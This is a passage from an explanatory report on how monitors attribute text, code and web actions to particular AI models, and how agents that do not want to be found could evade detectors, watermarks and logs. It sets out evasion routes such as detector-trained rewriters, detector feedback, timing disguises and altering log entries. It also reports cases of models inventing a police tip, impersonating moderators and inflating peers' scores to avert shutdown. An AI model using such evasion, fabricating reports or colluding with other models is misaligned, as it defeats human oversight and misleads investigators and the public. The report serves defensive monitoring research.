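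TinyStyler, the style-transfer model that Rivera Soto and colleagues tested, hid some of the original model's style from StyleDetect, but it also made the comments more predictable and so easier for Binoculars to detect. DIPPER, a larger paraphraser designed to evade detectors, had a similar but weaker effect. A mismatch between the two detectors could be a sign of rewriting, though Rivera Soto and colleagues didn't test a rule based on it. That rule would miss disguises that don't raise Binoculars' score, such as GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases.

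Paraphrased text can also be easier to detect on average but evade detection more often at a strict threshold. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the Binoculars detector's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935, but the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike, so more of them scored above most human texts, but fewer scored high enough to cross the threshold.

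Text from rewriters trained against detectors can have the opposite problem and score as too human, as StealthRL's did on Binoculars. A monitor could treat such scores as suspicious too, but this would also flag some people who write oddly.

Measures that detect machine writing may not work for machine editing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with texts that eight open models had written from scratch. The machine texts' vocabulary was more varied, by two standard deviations above the human average, and their word use was more even (higher entropy), by one standard deviation. A simple classifier using 14 such features was right more than 90% of the time for most models.

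The researchers then had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts, following 31 different instructions. Vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and entropy fell instead of rising. The clearest change was in lexical density, the share of words that carry content. The 14 features were much less useful for distinguishing edited texts from untouched ones, but neural detectors trained to recognise editing did considerably better. A monitor who looks for a weaker version of ordinary machine style may therefore miss the editing. The study covers only edits of human text, so it doesn't show how the same models would change another model's draft.

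Humanizers can leave traces in the content by changing quotations and names. Wang, Zhu and Chen tested 11 commercial humanizers and found that none kept more than four of 15 quoted phrases word for word. The open humanizer reworded most of the quotations in the federal texts, and in one test it also changed "Champlain Towers South" to "Champlian Towers South". The quotations were mainly statements by named people, and a monitor can compare a public statement with the original. People misquote too, but if nearly every quotation in a text keeps its meaning but not its exact words, a monitor would have good reason to suspect a rewriter.

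Experienced readers may notice signs that automatic detectors miss. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), researchers asked expert readers which clues they relied on, then instructed a language model to avoid those clues. Many automatic detectors did considerably worse on the resulting articles, but the experts as a group were not fooled. The model was OpenAI's o1-Pro, so the result may not hold for 2026 models that are better at imitating human writing.

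### Which model did the rewriting?

Perrone and Romano tested whether detectors still catch a model's text after the same model rewords it. Four small open models each wrote texts and then rewrote them. At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of the first drafts and 78.3% of the rewrites, and Binoculars caught 93.5% and 83.0%. Rewording by the same model therefore removed little of what these detectors measure. It probably doesn't remove much of the model's own style either, since the same model wrote both versions, but Perrone and Romano did not test whether the rewrites could be attributed to a particular model.

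Modarres and colleagues found that a rewriter leaves only a faint trace of its own, so the monitor's task is harder when a second model does the rewriting. Even a correct identification names only the rewriter. If someone uses GPT to reword Claude's text, a match with GPT doesn't directly show that the text came from Claude. The match may still be a valuable lead, because a provider that keeps logs would have both the rewriter's output and its input, which still has the source's style. There is no such log if the hider runs an open model on their own computer.

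Some methods detect machine writing by having a language model rewrite the text. In RAIDAR, which Perrone and Romano describe, a program then measures how much the text changed. Models change machine writing less than human writing, presumably because machine writing is already close to what they would have written. But if a chatbot has already rewritten a person's letter, a second rewrite may also change little. The method would then recognise the machine's wording without revealing who supplied the content.

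Scoring the rewritten versions instead works less well. In an experiment reported in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a program paraphrased each text five times and Fast-DetectGPT scored the paraphrases. On undisguised texts, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases mostly reflected the paraphrasing program. The test set was small, with 100 human and 100 machine texts.

### Honest people rewrite too

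Signs of rewriting don't show why someone rewrote a text. A job applicant may ask a chatbot to correct her English, a witness may translate a statement, and an employee who reports fraud may hide her style to keep her job. Wang, Juola and Riddell studied disguise partly to protect whistleblowers and journalists.

Detectors often flag human writing that a model has rewritten. In Perrone and Romano's study, Binoculars was set to flag 1% of untouched human texts, but it flagged 15.1% of the human texts that a model had rewritten, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged about twice as many. The rate can be even higher after translation. In one collection used for *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the detector RADAR flagged 37% of human documents that had been translated into another language and back.

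Most tests disguise only the machine texts, so they would not reveal whether a detector is recognising machine writing or the disguise. Translating only the machine texts raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956. Translating the human texts as well lowered it to 0.554, barely better than guessing, which shows that RADAR was mainly recognising translation in the first test.

How often a flag is right therefore depends on how many honest writers use the same tools. Suppose a tip line receives 1,000 messages, ten of them from machines that reworded their own drafts. At the rates Perrone and Romano measured, Binoculars would flag about eight of the ten. If all the other senders wrote without help, it would also flag about ten of their messages, and nearly half of the flags would be right. If a chatbot had polished 300 of the human messages, Binoculars would flag about 52 human messages, and only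 one flag in seven would be right.

A monitor can reduce the confusion by making finer distinctions. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that estimates, word by word, where AI has edited a text. The detector's overall score rises when AI edits a text further, falls when a person edits a machine's text, and hardly changes when one person edits another's. It could therefore spare people from suspicion if a colleague revised their work, but not if a chatbot did. When it sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, its average F1 across the three groups was 0.916.

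Another detector, *IdeaLens* (2026), examines a text's ideas instead of its wording. The researchers extracted outlines from 500 documents labelled as human and 500 labelled as AI, then had a model paraphrase all the outlines. Pangram rated almost every human document's paraphrased outline as AI, while IdeaLens could still separate the two groups. This would help an honest writer who uses a chatbot to word her own ideas. However, the test used outlines, and a three-sentence tip contains few ideas to examine.

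How much AI editing a detector should flag is partly a decision about rules. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on human texts with different amounts of AI editing and concludes that there is no fixed boundary and that the threshold depends on how much editing is acceptable. A school might forbid paraphrasing but allow grammar correction, while a police tip line has no reason to forbid either.

The boundary may also be moving because people's vocabulary is changing. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes an analysis of 18,989 research abstracts by Fırat Mıhcı, who founded a company that sells a humanizer. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics but hardly rose in mathematics. The analysis can't show whether models wrote the abstracts or researchers picked up the words. If researchers picked them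 up, a detector trained on older human writing could mistake an ordinary author for someone who used a rewriter.

A flag for rewriting can still justify checking records or asking the writer a question. Someone who had a chatbot polish a letter can often explain this and show the earlier draft, but a whistleblower may be unable to do so without giving up the anonymity that the disguise was meant to protect.

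## Can code and actions be traced to a model as prose can?

An agent that fixes a bug or fills a shopping basket may write very little prose. It still makes choices that a monitor can measure, and how much they reveal depends on how much the task leaves open:

| Output | What the task fixes | What the model still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The language's grammar, the names of library functions, what the program must do | Variable names, comments, spacing, order of steps, handling of errors |
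| Commands and tool calls | The available tools and the format of their inputs | Which tool to use, how often to check the result, what to do after an error |
| Structured reports | Headings and fields, sometimes a role | Wording, length and layout within each field |
| Actions on a web page | The buttons and links | Route, pauses, scrolling, clicks or keys |

### Programs written from scratch

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) turned 300 templates into 4,000 programming tasks and had eight models write a C program for each. They discarded exact duplicates and programs that didn't compile, then trained classifiers on 80% of the rest. The best classifier, a fine-tuned encoder, picked the correct model out of five for 95.4% of the held-out programs, compared with 20% for guessing. It also distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.6% of the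 time.

These figures may be somewhat inflated. Each template produced about 13 tasks, and the researchers don't mention keeping the templates used for training separate from those used for testing, so the classifier had probably already seen each model solve nearly the same problems. They also tried some entirely new tasks, but report only the classifier's confidence on them, not its accuracy.

Much of the evidence was in the comments, which are prose. Removing them lowered one encoder's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%. Measures of program structure, by contrast, changed simpler classifiers' accuracy at separating the two GPT models by at most about 0.4 points.

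Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, tested what happens when software rewrites the code. Twenty models each solved 250 tasks ten times, which gave 50,000 programs. Standard tools then shortened the identifiers (the names of variables and functions), or obfuscated the programs to make them hard to read and partly restored them. The table shows the accuracy of the researchers' own encoder:

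| Version of the code | Five OpenAI models | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Identifiers shortened | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Obfuscated, then partly restored | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Removing comments, spaces and line breaks from the code had nearly the same effect as shortening the identifiers. Code left obfuscated was harder to attribute, which Tihanyi and colleagues put down to its extra length.

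Structure can survive these changes because the program still has to work. Suppose one model checks that a file exists before opening it, while another opens it without checking and handles any error. A tool can rename every variable in both programs without removing that difference.

Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers rely on structure and on dataflow, the way values pass from one part of a program to another, but their evidence is indirect. On a scale from 0 to 1, dataflow similarity averaged 0.40 for two programs by the same model and 0.19 for two programs by different models. But short runs of tokens separated the models about as well (0.25 against 0.04). After renaming, the accuracy of a simple classifier that only counted up to 400 tokens, with no information about structure, fell only slightly, from 88.7% to 86.5%. Some of the surviving evidence may therefore be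 ordinary vocabulary, such as library calls and error messages, which a renaming tool has to leave alone.

The researchers also appear to have retrained the classifiers on each version of the code. A monitor trained only on the original code might do much worse, as Armstrong found with paraphrased prose.

### Coding agents in public repositories

In real projects, agents mostly edit code that others wrote. They submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change with a title, a description and one or more commits, each with its own message. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests to identify whether each came from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. Its average F1 score, weighted by each agent's share of the pull requests, was 0.972. But Codex made 65% of the pull requests, so the average mostly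 reflects Codex. The classifier recognized only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

Some of this apparent style came from signatures that several agents add, such as a line crediting them as co-author or a link to their own website. Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), removed these lines and the agents' names before measuring anything. The first study had found multi-line commit messages to be the most telling feature of Codex. Once the signatures were gone, Codex stood out for its brevity instead, because an added credit line had made other agents' one-line messages look longer than they were.

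Removing the signatures lowered a text-based classifier's weighted F1 only from 0.973 to 0.947, but its score for Claude Code fell from 0.717 to 0.446. Descriptions and commit messages were far more useful than the code, with an F1 of 0.890 on a more balanced sample, compared with 0.589 for the code alone.

That is far below the results for whole programs. An agent editing an existing project has to follow that project's conventions, which leaves less room for the agent's own habits. Ghaleb also used general-purpose code encoders without fine-tuning them for the task, so a specialised classifier might do better.

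Identifying a coding agent doesn't necessarily identify the model. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit titled "Initial plan", which seems to come from the harness rather than the model. Copilot and Cursor can also run models from several laboratories.

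Detection is harder still when agents are rare. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and masked the signatures. In their main test, agents made 5.9% of the commits. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.859 and caught half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged were labelled as an agent's. Agents may have made more of the flagged commits than that, because the researchers labelled a commit "human" when they found no sign of an agent, and some developers remove those signs.

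The detectors relied heavily on length. In a typical repository, the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. The same kind of detector, trained without any of Claude Code's commits, had an AUROC of 0.524 on them, barely better than guessing.

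### Clicks, pauses and tool calls

A website can observe an agent's actions even if the agent writes nothing. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same harness. A script on the pages recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. A classifier identified the model from a complete session with an average F1 of 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. It needed a fairly long session, scoring 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

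Timing was the strongest evidence, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. These patterns depend on both the model and the harness. A classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on another, though training on both brought the average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A monitor who doesn't know which harness an agent uses therefore needs samples from every likely combination of model and harness.

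A monitor who can give the agent tasks can learn more. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, designed coding tasks that show whether an agent checks its own changes, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. With separate reference samples for each of three harnesses, their method identified the correct model out of 24 between 91.4% and 98.9% of the time. When some of the models had no reference samples, it told known from unknown models with a balanced accuracy of about 80%. The method suits a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped in a different model, but an investigator can rarely set coding tasks for a stranger's agent.

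*AgentTrace* (2026) describes a similar method that compares the inputs an agent gives its tools and the errors that come back. *CAPTA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. The monitor asks each candidate model the same questions many times and records how often it picks each option. Suppose model A picks the first of two options 80% of the time and model B picks it 40% of the time. If the unknown agent picks it in 7 of 10 independent answers, those answers favour A by nearly 5 to 1:

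(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.4⁷ × 0.6³) ≈ 4.7

*CAPTA* combines the evidence from all the questions by adding up the logarithms of such probabilities, and names the model with the highest total.

Prose can help identify a model even when the threat comes from its actions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) proposes a trap for agents that carry out cyberattacks, in which certain tools work only after the agent justifies its request. The justification gives the monitor a sample of free-form prose from an agent that might otherwise have sent only commands. The design relies on prose because an agent's actions depend strongly on its task, which makes them harder to compare.

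### Reports written in an assigned role

In some systems, several models assess the same material and then read one another's assessments. Developers may hide the models' names to prevent favouritism, since earlier experiments found that models inflate scores to protect other models from being shut down. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether the models can still be identified from their writing.

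Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 political statements five times, with the same role and instructions. Two open models, Qwen and Llama, made up a fifth category, "unknown". A small fine-tuned classifier had an F1 of 0.991 on statements it had not seen in training, and 0.978 on another 24 new ones. Guessing would score about 0.2. The classifier had trained on texts by both models in the "unknown" category, so that category is a weak test of how it handles unfamiliar models.

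The models themselves varied in how well they recognized each other's output. Without examples, Claude named the right one of the four commercial families 70.4% of the time, while Llama, on a small sample, did no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples, Claude's F1 rose to 0.996. Dietrich sees tentative evidence that Claude recognizes its own writing, because it identified 79.1% of its own texts but only 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. That evidence is weak, since Claude identified 96.9% of Gemini's.

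Hiding the models' names left their writing style unchanged. GPT-5.2, for example, kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". In earlier work, Dietrich had found that hiding names reduced bias in the scores but did not eliminate it. The new study has no version with the names showing, so it doesn't show how much harder identification became when they were hidden. Dietrich recommends paraphrasing each report before another model reads it, but did not test this.

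An assigned format or role evidently leaves enough freedom for a model's style to show. A report's recommendations are a less stable clue. When Żatuchin trained a classifier on the text of answers about one subject area and tested it on another, its balanced accuracy was 89.9%. A classifier that used summary statistics, such as the number of brands per answer, assigned all 22 groups of gift recommendations to the wrong system. In the subject area used for training, one system had named slightly more brands per answer than the other, but in the gift answers it named about one and the other named about eight.

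### Which results faced a hider?

Most of these experiments tested ordinary variation, such as new tasks, new repositories or automatic reformatting. The tools that software developers use to compress and obfuscate JavaScript are not designed to mislead an attribution classifier.

Changes chosen to mislead a classifier can be much more damaging. Bisztray and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which such changes fooled two classifiers, built to identify human programmers, in 99% of attempts. They also cite a detector of AI-written code whose F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.65 on paraphrased code. Neither result shows how well a monitor could attribute a model's disguised code, since the first concerns human programmers and the second concerns detecting AI-written code, not identifying which model wrote it.

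Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two simple ways to disguise a model's actions. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal sessions, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the loss. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did than on when they did it. The second disguise prescribed a fixed browsing procedure for every model. On one set of shopping tasks, this lowered the average F1 from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised it to 0.955. A classifier trained on sessions with and without the procedure scored about 0.9 on each. Neither test gave the hider feedback from the classifier or a chance to respond to the retraining.

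| Study | Ordinary variation | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues, C programs | Comments removed | None |
| Tihanyi and colleagues, JavaScript | Renaming, compression, obfuscation | None aimed at the classifier |
| Ghaleb, pull requests | New repositories, languages and dates | Signatures removed |
| Horikawa and colleagues, commits | New repositories, agents and dates | Signatures removed |
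| Lugoloobi and colleagues, browsing | New tasks and harness | Delays and a fixed procedure, without feedback |
| Dietrich, political analyses | New statements | Names hidden, style unchanged |

In their study of coding agents, Wang and colleagues consider a provider that alters a model's instructions or actions to make it pass for another, but the accuracies given above are for unaltered models. They also cite GhostPrint, a study showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, so forgery is a risk for tests of behaviour as well as tests of prose.

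Disguising its actions could harm an agent's work more than rewording its messages would. Adding delays would only slow the agent down, but if it stopped checking its changes to resemble a more careless model, it would also make more mistakes.

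## What does this mean for tracing an AI agent that does not want to be found?

A style match can give a monitor a lead on a hidden agent, but it is rarely enough to find the agent. Further progress depends on which records the monitor can access. A platform has its users' messages and accounts, a laboratory can look up what its own model wrote, and an outside investigator may have only a single text.

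### A platform with a million messages

Suppose a platform receives a million messages, and a hidden agent wrote 100 of them. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the agent's messages. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

A good disguise makes this far worse. The four open detectors that Ranganath and Ramesh tested on StealthRL's rewrites caught 2.4% of them on average, at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the platform would catch about two of the agent's messages and wrongly flag 10,000 others. The last row of the table uses the rates that Gemini 4 Carbon achieved on undisguised text:

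| Case | TPR | FPR | Agent's messages flagged | Other messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Trained disguise, open detectors | 2.4% | 1% | 2 | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, no disguise | 97% | 0.01% | 97 | 100 | 49% |

In the middle row, about one flag in 4,000 is correct, compared with one in 10,000 for a reviewer who picks messages at random. That row is pessimistic, because the rewriter had trained against two of the four detectors and all four were weak to begin with.

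The last row is probably too optimistic, even for undisguised text. The 0.01% is based on a single error among the nearly 10,000 human texts that Desai and colleagues used. A detector that wrongly flags 0.03% of human writing would have roughly a one in twenty chance of making no errors on that many texts. At 0.03%, the platform would get 300 false alarms. A tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 human texts without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%.

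The example also assumes that people wrote all the other messages. If 50,000 of them came from customers who let a chatbot write for them, the good detector would correctly flag 45,000 of those as machine-written. To find one agent among them, the platform would need either attribution, which disguise harms more than it harms detection, or some way to link the agent's messages to each other. If all 100 of the agent's messages came from one account, the platform could pool them, and 90 flags in 100 would stand out.

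A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose account records look suspicious for 90% of the agent's messages and 1% of everyone else's. Flagging only messages that fail both checks would cut the good detector's 1,090 flags to 81 correct ones and about ten wrong ones. A second style detector would help much less, because it is likely to be wrong about the same people, such as those who asked a chatbot to correct their English. So a platform can use style to decide which accounts to examine, but it shouldn't suspend anyone over one flagged message.

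### An investigator with one message

An outside investigator can conclude much less. If the message is as short as the Philadelphia tip, its style is no help at all.

If the investigator had several hundred undisguised words from the agent, they could ask a frontier model which laboratory to suspect, and the answer would be a reasonable guide to which one to contact first. The answer would be much less reliable if the agent had reworded the message, and a forger could have written the message so that the frontier model would name a laboratory of the forger's choice.

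However, only a few laboratories run the most widely used models. If they are willing to search their records, the investigator can ask all of them, so a wrong guess based on style does little harm. Style then matters mainly for deciding whether the message is worth a request, or for justifying the request to a court.

The time the message arrived may be more useful than anything in its wording. A laboratory can use that time and the address of the web form to work out where in its logs to look.

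### A laboratory searching its own logs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposed countering paraphrasing with retrieval, which means searching logs for a text of similar meaning. The provider stores what its model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, a program measures how close it is in meaning to each stored output and reports a match if the closest one passes a threshold. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so it changes this measurement much less than it changes the style. The paper's experiments suggested that the method could work at scale.

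Repeated rewriting weakens retrieval. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that nobody knows whether the search missed texts that still meant the same or whether the meaning had changed. The difference matters for an agent because a message with an order number or a street name has to keep those details to serve its purpose, and the search can match on them.

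Searching a large log can also produce false matches, especially for short, ordinary texts. Many people and models could write that they saw someone matching a description and would like a call. If one stored output in ten million resembles such a message by chance, a log of a billion outputs contains about 100 false matches. If the investigator knows the day and the website, and this narrows the search to 100,000 outputs, the expected number falls to 0.01.

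Text from an agent is easier to look up than text from a chatbot in one respect. When an agent fills in a form, its model has to produce both the text and the instruction to submit it. The provider's log of the agent's actions therefore contains the final wording, the address it was sent to and the time, even if the agent reworded its draft many times. If a separate program produced the final wording and sent it directly, that wording would be missing from the log, but the draft and the command that started the program would probably be there.

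Retrieval has other limits, even when the text isn't disguised. Only the model's owner can do it, so outsiders have to trust a company that may prefer not to find a match. Storing conversations also raises privacy concerns, according to the survey. A provider can't search conversations that it deleted after a few weeks, or that it never kept because it had promised a customer not to.

If a provider finds the exact text in its records with a matching time and address, it can be practically certain that its model wrote the message, and it knows which customer ran the agent. Finding nothing proves much less, because the record may have expired or the model may have run on another company's servers.

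### How an agent differs from the people and tools in the experiments

An agent can routinely reword every message with very little effort. The volunteers who disguised their own essays had to concentrate for 500 words, and most people would slip back into their usual style after a few weeks of doing this.

The agent may also be able to draw on detection research, much of which is public and probably in its training data, but this helps less than one might expect. In Armstrong's tests, a rewrite meant to defeat stylometry worked little better than an ordinary paraphrase. A new model may also be unable to identify its own writing habits, because its training data contains few examples of its own writing.

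The strongest disguises worked because of feedback from a detector. An agent with a terminal and an internet connection could run an open detector, and one with a budget could pay for a commercial detector. Either agent would still have to guess which detector the monitor uses, and the extra steps would appear in its provider's log. An agent that can only fill in forms cannot get feedback from a detector.

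The agent's task may be the biggest obstacle to hiding. An agent that has to answer a customer, negotiate a price or report a result can't choose its topics or stay silent, whereas a spammer can discard a message that a detector catches and send another. A long task may also force the agent to write more than it can safely hide. Its clicks and code can also leave traces that rewording doesn't remove.

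In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Has a model hidden its authorship without being told to?

In every experiment on disguise, a person told the model to disguise its writing. The two incidents from 2026 don't clearly show a model disguising its style on its own either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote as if it were a witness and left the name and contact fields blank, but making up a tip would be enough to explain both, and the published accounts don't mention any attempt to change its style. The agents on the German wiki impersonated the site's moderators, but they also said they were OpenAI's, which would be odd if they were trying to hide their origin.

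Neither the disguise studies nor the accounts of these incidents document a model that changed its style to avoid attribution without being prompted to. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an outsider wouldn't notice a successful disguise, and a provider would notice only if it looked for agents that reword finished messages for no apparent reason.

Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled test of whether an agent disguises its writing without being told to. They could give it two versions of the same task, one of which would go better if nobody recognized the agent, and not mention style in either. If its messages were harder to attribute in that version, the agent would have changed its writing on its own. The test would also have to rule out reasons other than hiding, such as a setting that calls for more formal writing.

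### Which laws require marked text

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

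The code of practice is voluntary and sets out one way to comply. The European Commission lists ten examples of companies that signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the ten is a Chinese laboratory, but they are a small share of the roughly 190 signatories.

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for an image file, but only a watermark for plain text, which can't carry metadata. Text needs the watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the chairs who drafted the code, said that marking would harm the quality of very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

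The code's commitment to keep marks working under varying conditions does not cover systems that use only one kind of mark, as is normal for plain text. The Act itself still requires robustness "as far as this is technically feasible". The code makes it optional to keep logs or fingerprints of outputs. It also lets providers limit text detectors to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers and journalists, until the technology is more reliable.

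The Commission's guidelines count rewriting as generation when it goes well beyond correcting grammar and polishing style. A company that sells a humanizer in the EU therefore probably has to mark the humanizer's output, though a product designed to avoid detection seems unlikely to do this well.

No US federal law requires text watermarks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text.

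### Which providers mark text, and how well the marks hold

Anthropic's watermarking has the widest coverage. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, whose text is watermarked worldwide. On six of the older models, including Haiku 4.5, the watermark is less reliable when a developer changes how the model picks its words. Regulators, police forces, researchers and journalists can apply to use the detector.

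OpenAI chose a narrower approach. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 5 the company promised to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU within weeks. The watermark is off by default for developers who use OpenAI's models through the programming interface, though they can turn it on. Many agents run through that interface, and someone who wants an untraceable agent has no reason to turn the watermark on. Google uses its own method, SynthID, in Gemini, according to CEPA.

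Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally uses a random number to pick one. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. A detector with the key can check whether the words in a text fit those numbers more often than they would by chance.

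OpenAI's method, textGrain, uses the key to shift the probabilities of words instead. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, gives an example from Li Xiang, the method's lead author, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the probability is still 50%, but someone who knows the key can look for the shift.

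Both methods need text in which the model can choose between different words. Anthropic warns that code, facts and very short passages carry little of the signal. On psychology texts, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages and 80% of 200-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics. In 400-token texts, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

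A false positive rate of 1% may be good enough for checking a single suspicious text, but it is too high for a platform that scans a million messages, because it means 10,000 false alarms. The platform could demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more marked texts. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts are both roughly bell-shaped and equally spread, a detector that catches 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 60% at 0.01%, and one that catches 17% would catch about 1%.

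A watermark has one advantage over a fingerprint against an agent that rewords its own messages. Anthropic points out that a translation by Claude carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word. The same should apply to a paraphrase, so an agent that rewrites its draft with the watermarked model it runs on would replace the old mark with a new one. To leave no watermark, the agent would need a person or an unmarked model to do the rewriting. If it used another company's watermarked model, the text would point to that company, whose logs might contain the draft.

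Restricting access to the detectors also makes it harder for an agent to keep adjusting its text until the watermark is gone, because it can't easily check whether each change worked. OpenAI plans to release textGrain's code, but the code wouldn't let an agent check this without the secret key.

A watermark alone doesn't identify a person. Claude's mark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the conversation, so an investigator who finds it has to ask Anthropic to search its logs. The mark also doesn't show that Claude was the original author, because someone may have used Claude only to translate the text. Each provider has its own key, so an investigator who doesn't suspect a particular provider has to try one detector after another. A May 2026 study for the European Commission assessed marking methods partly on whether a single detector could serve all providers, and the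 code sets February 2, 2027 as the date for a shared solution.

None of this would have helped the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its tip two weeks before the European rules took effect. The model's text now carries a watermark, but a forty-word tip would contain too little of the watermark to detect.

### Accounts, network addresses and signed records

A website usually records the network address of each visitor, and a platform may also have a phone number, a payment card and a history of logins. The platform can use these records to link messages whose wording has nothing in common. If 40 accounts with different writing styles signed up from the same network address within an hour, the platform has little need for stylometry to link them.

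These records are less useful when an agent shares its address with thousands of harmless programs in the same data centre, or connects through a service that hides its location. An agent that takes over an established account inherits a real person's history. Outsiders also need the platform's cooperation or a court order to see most of this information.

Signed records could offer stronger evidence. A provider can give its agents a secret key to sign every request to a website, and publish a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a forger couldn't frame the provider by imitating its model's style. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish proof attached when a text is made from inference based on the text afterwards, which yields only probabilities.

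A provider can protect its own log in a similar way. Each entry includes a checksum of the entry before it, so if anyone later alters or deletes an entry, the checksums no longer match. This works only if the agent can't act outside the logged system and someone keeps a copy of the latest checksum where the agent can't change it. Without that copy, the agent could alter an entry and recompute every checksum after it.

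An agent or its user can leave off the signature. As long as people browse the web without signatures, a missing one is only weak evidence that a visitor is an agent, and a website that blocked all unsigned visitors would block people too. Signatures can therefore identify agents that want to be recognized, but they help narrow the search for the rest only if most honest agents use them.

European rules now push honest agents to identify themselves. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, as Uuk notes, but its transparency duties cover them when they deal with people or generate content. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to Orrick, developers must design agents to disclose, at every new interaction, that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. But the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, so a one-way message through a web form may fall outside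 the duty. They also exclude exchanges between machines that don't reach a person.

### Open models on private computers

Nearly all of these aids depend on a provider that runs the model and is willing to help. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no lab has a log of its output. The user can also decline to sign anything and can often get around a watermark.

Style evidence works as well on an open-weight model as on any other, but knowing the model is less help in finding who ran it. If an investigator correctly attributes a message to Claude, Anthropic may be able to find the customer. Anyone can download Kimi K3, however, and its maker, Moonshot, has no record of what other people do with their copies.

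The investigator then has to rely on records of what the agent touched outside its own computer. The website it wrote to has a record of a network address and a time. A large open model needs expensive processors, and if the user rented them, the rental company has a record of the account and payment. A small model that only rewords text can run on a laptop, which leaves no rental record. If a commercial model wrote the draft and a small private one reworded it, the best remaining evidence is the draft in the commercial provider's log. The provider can find it by searching for text with a similar meaning, if someone asks before the log is deleted.
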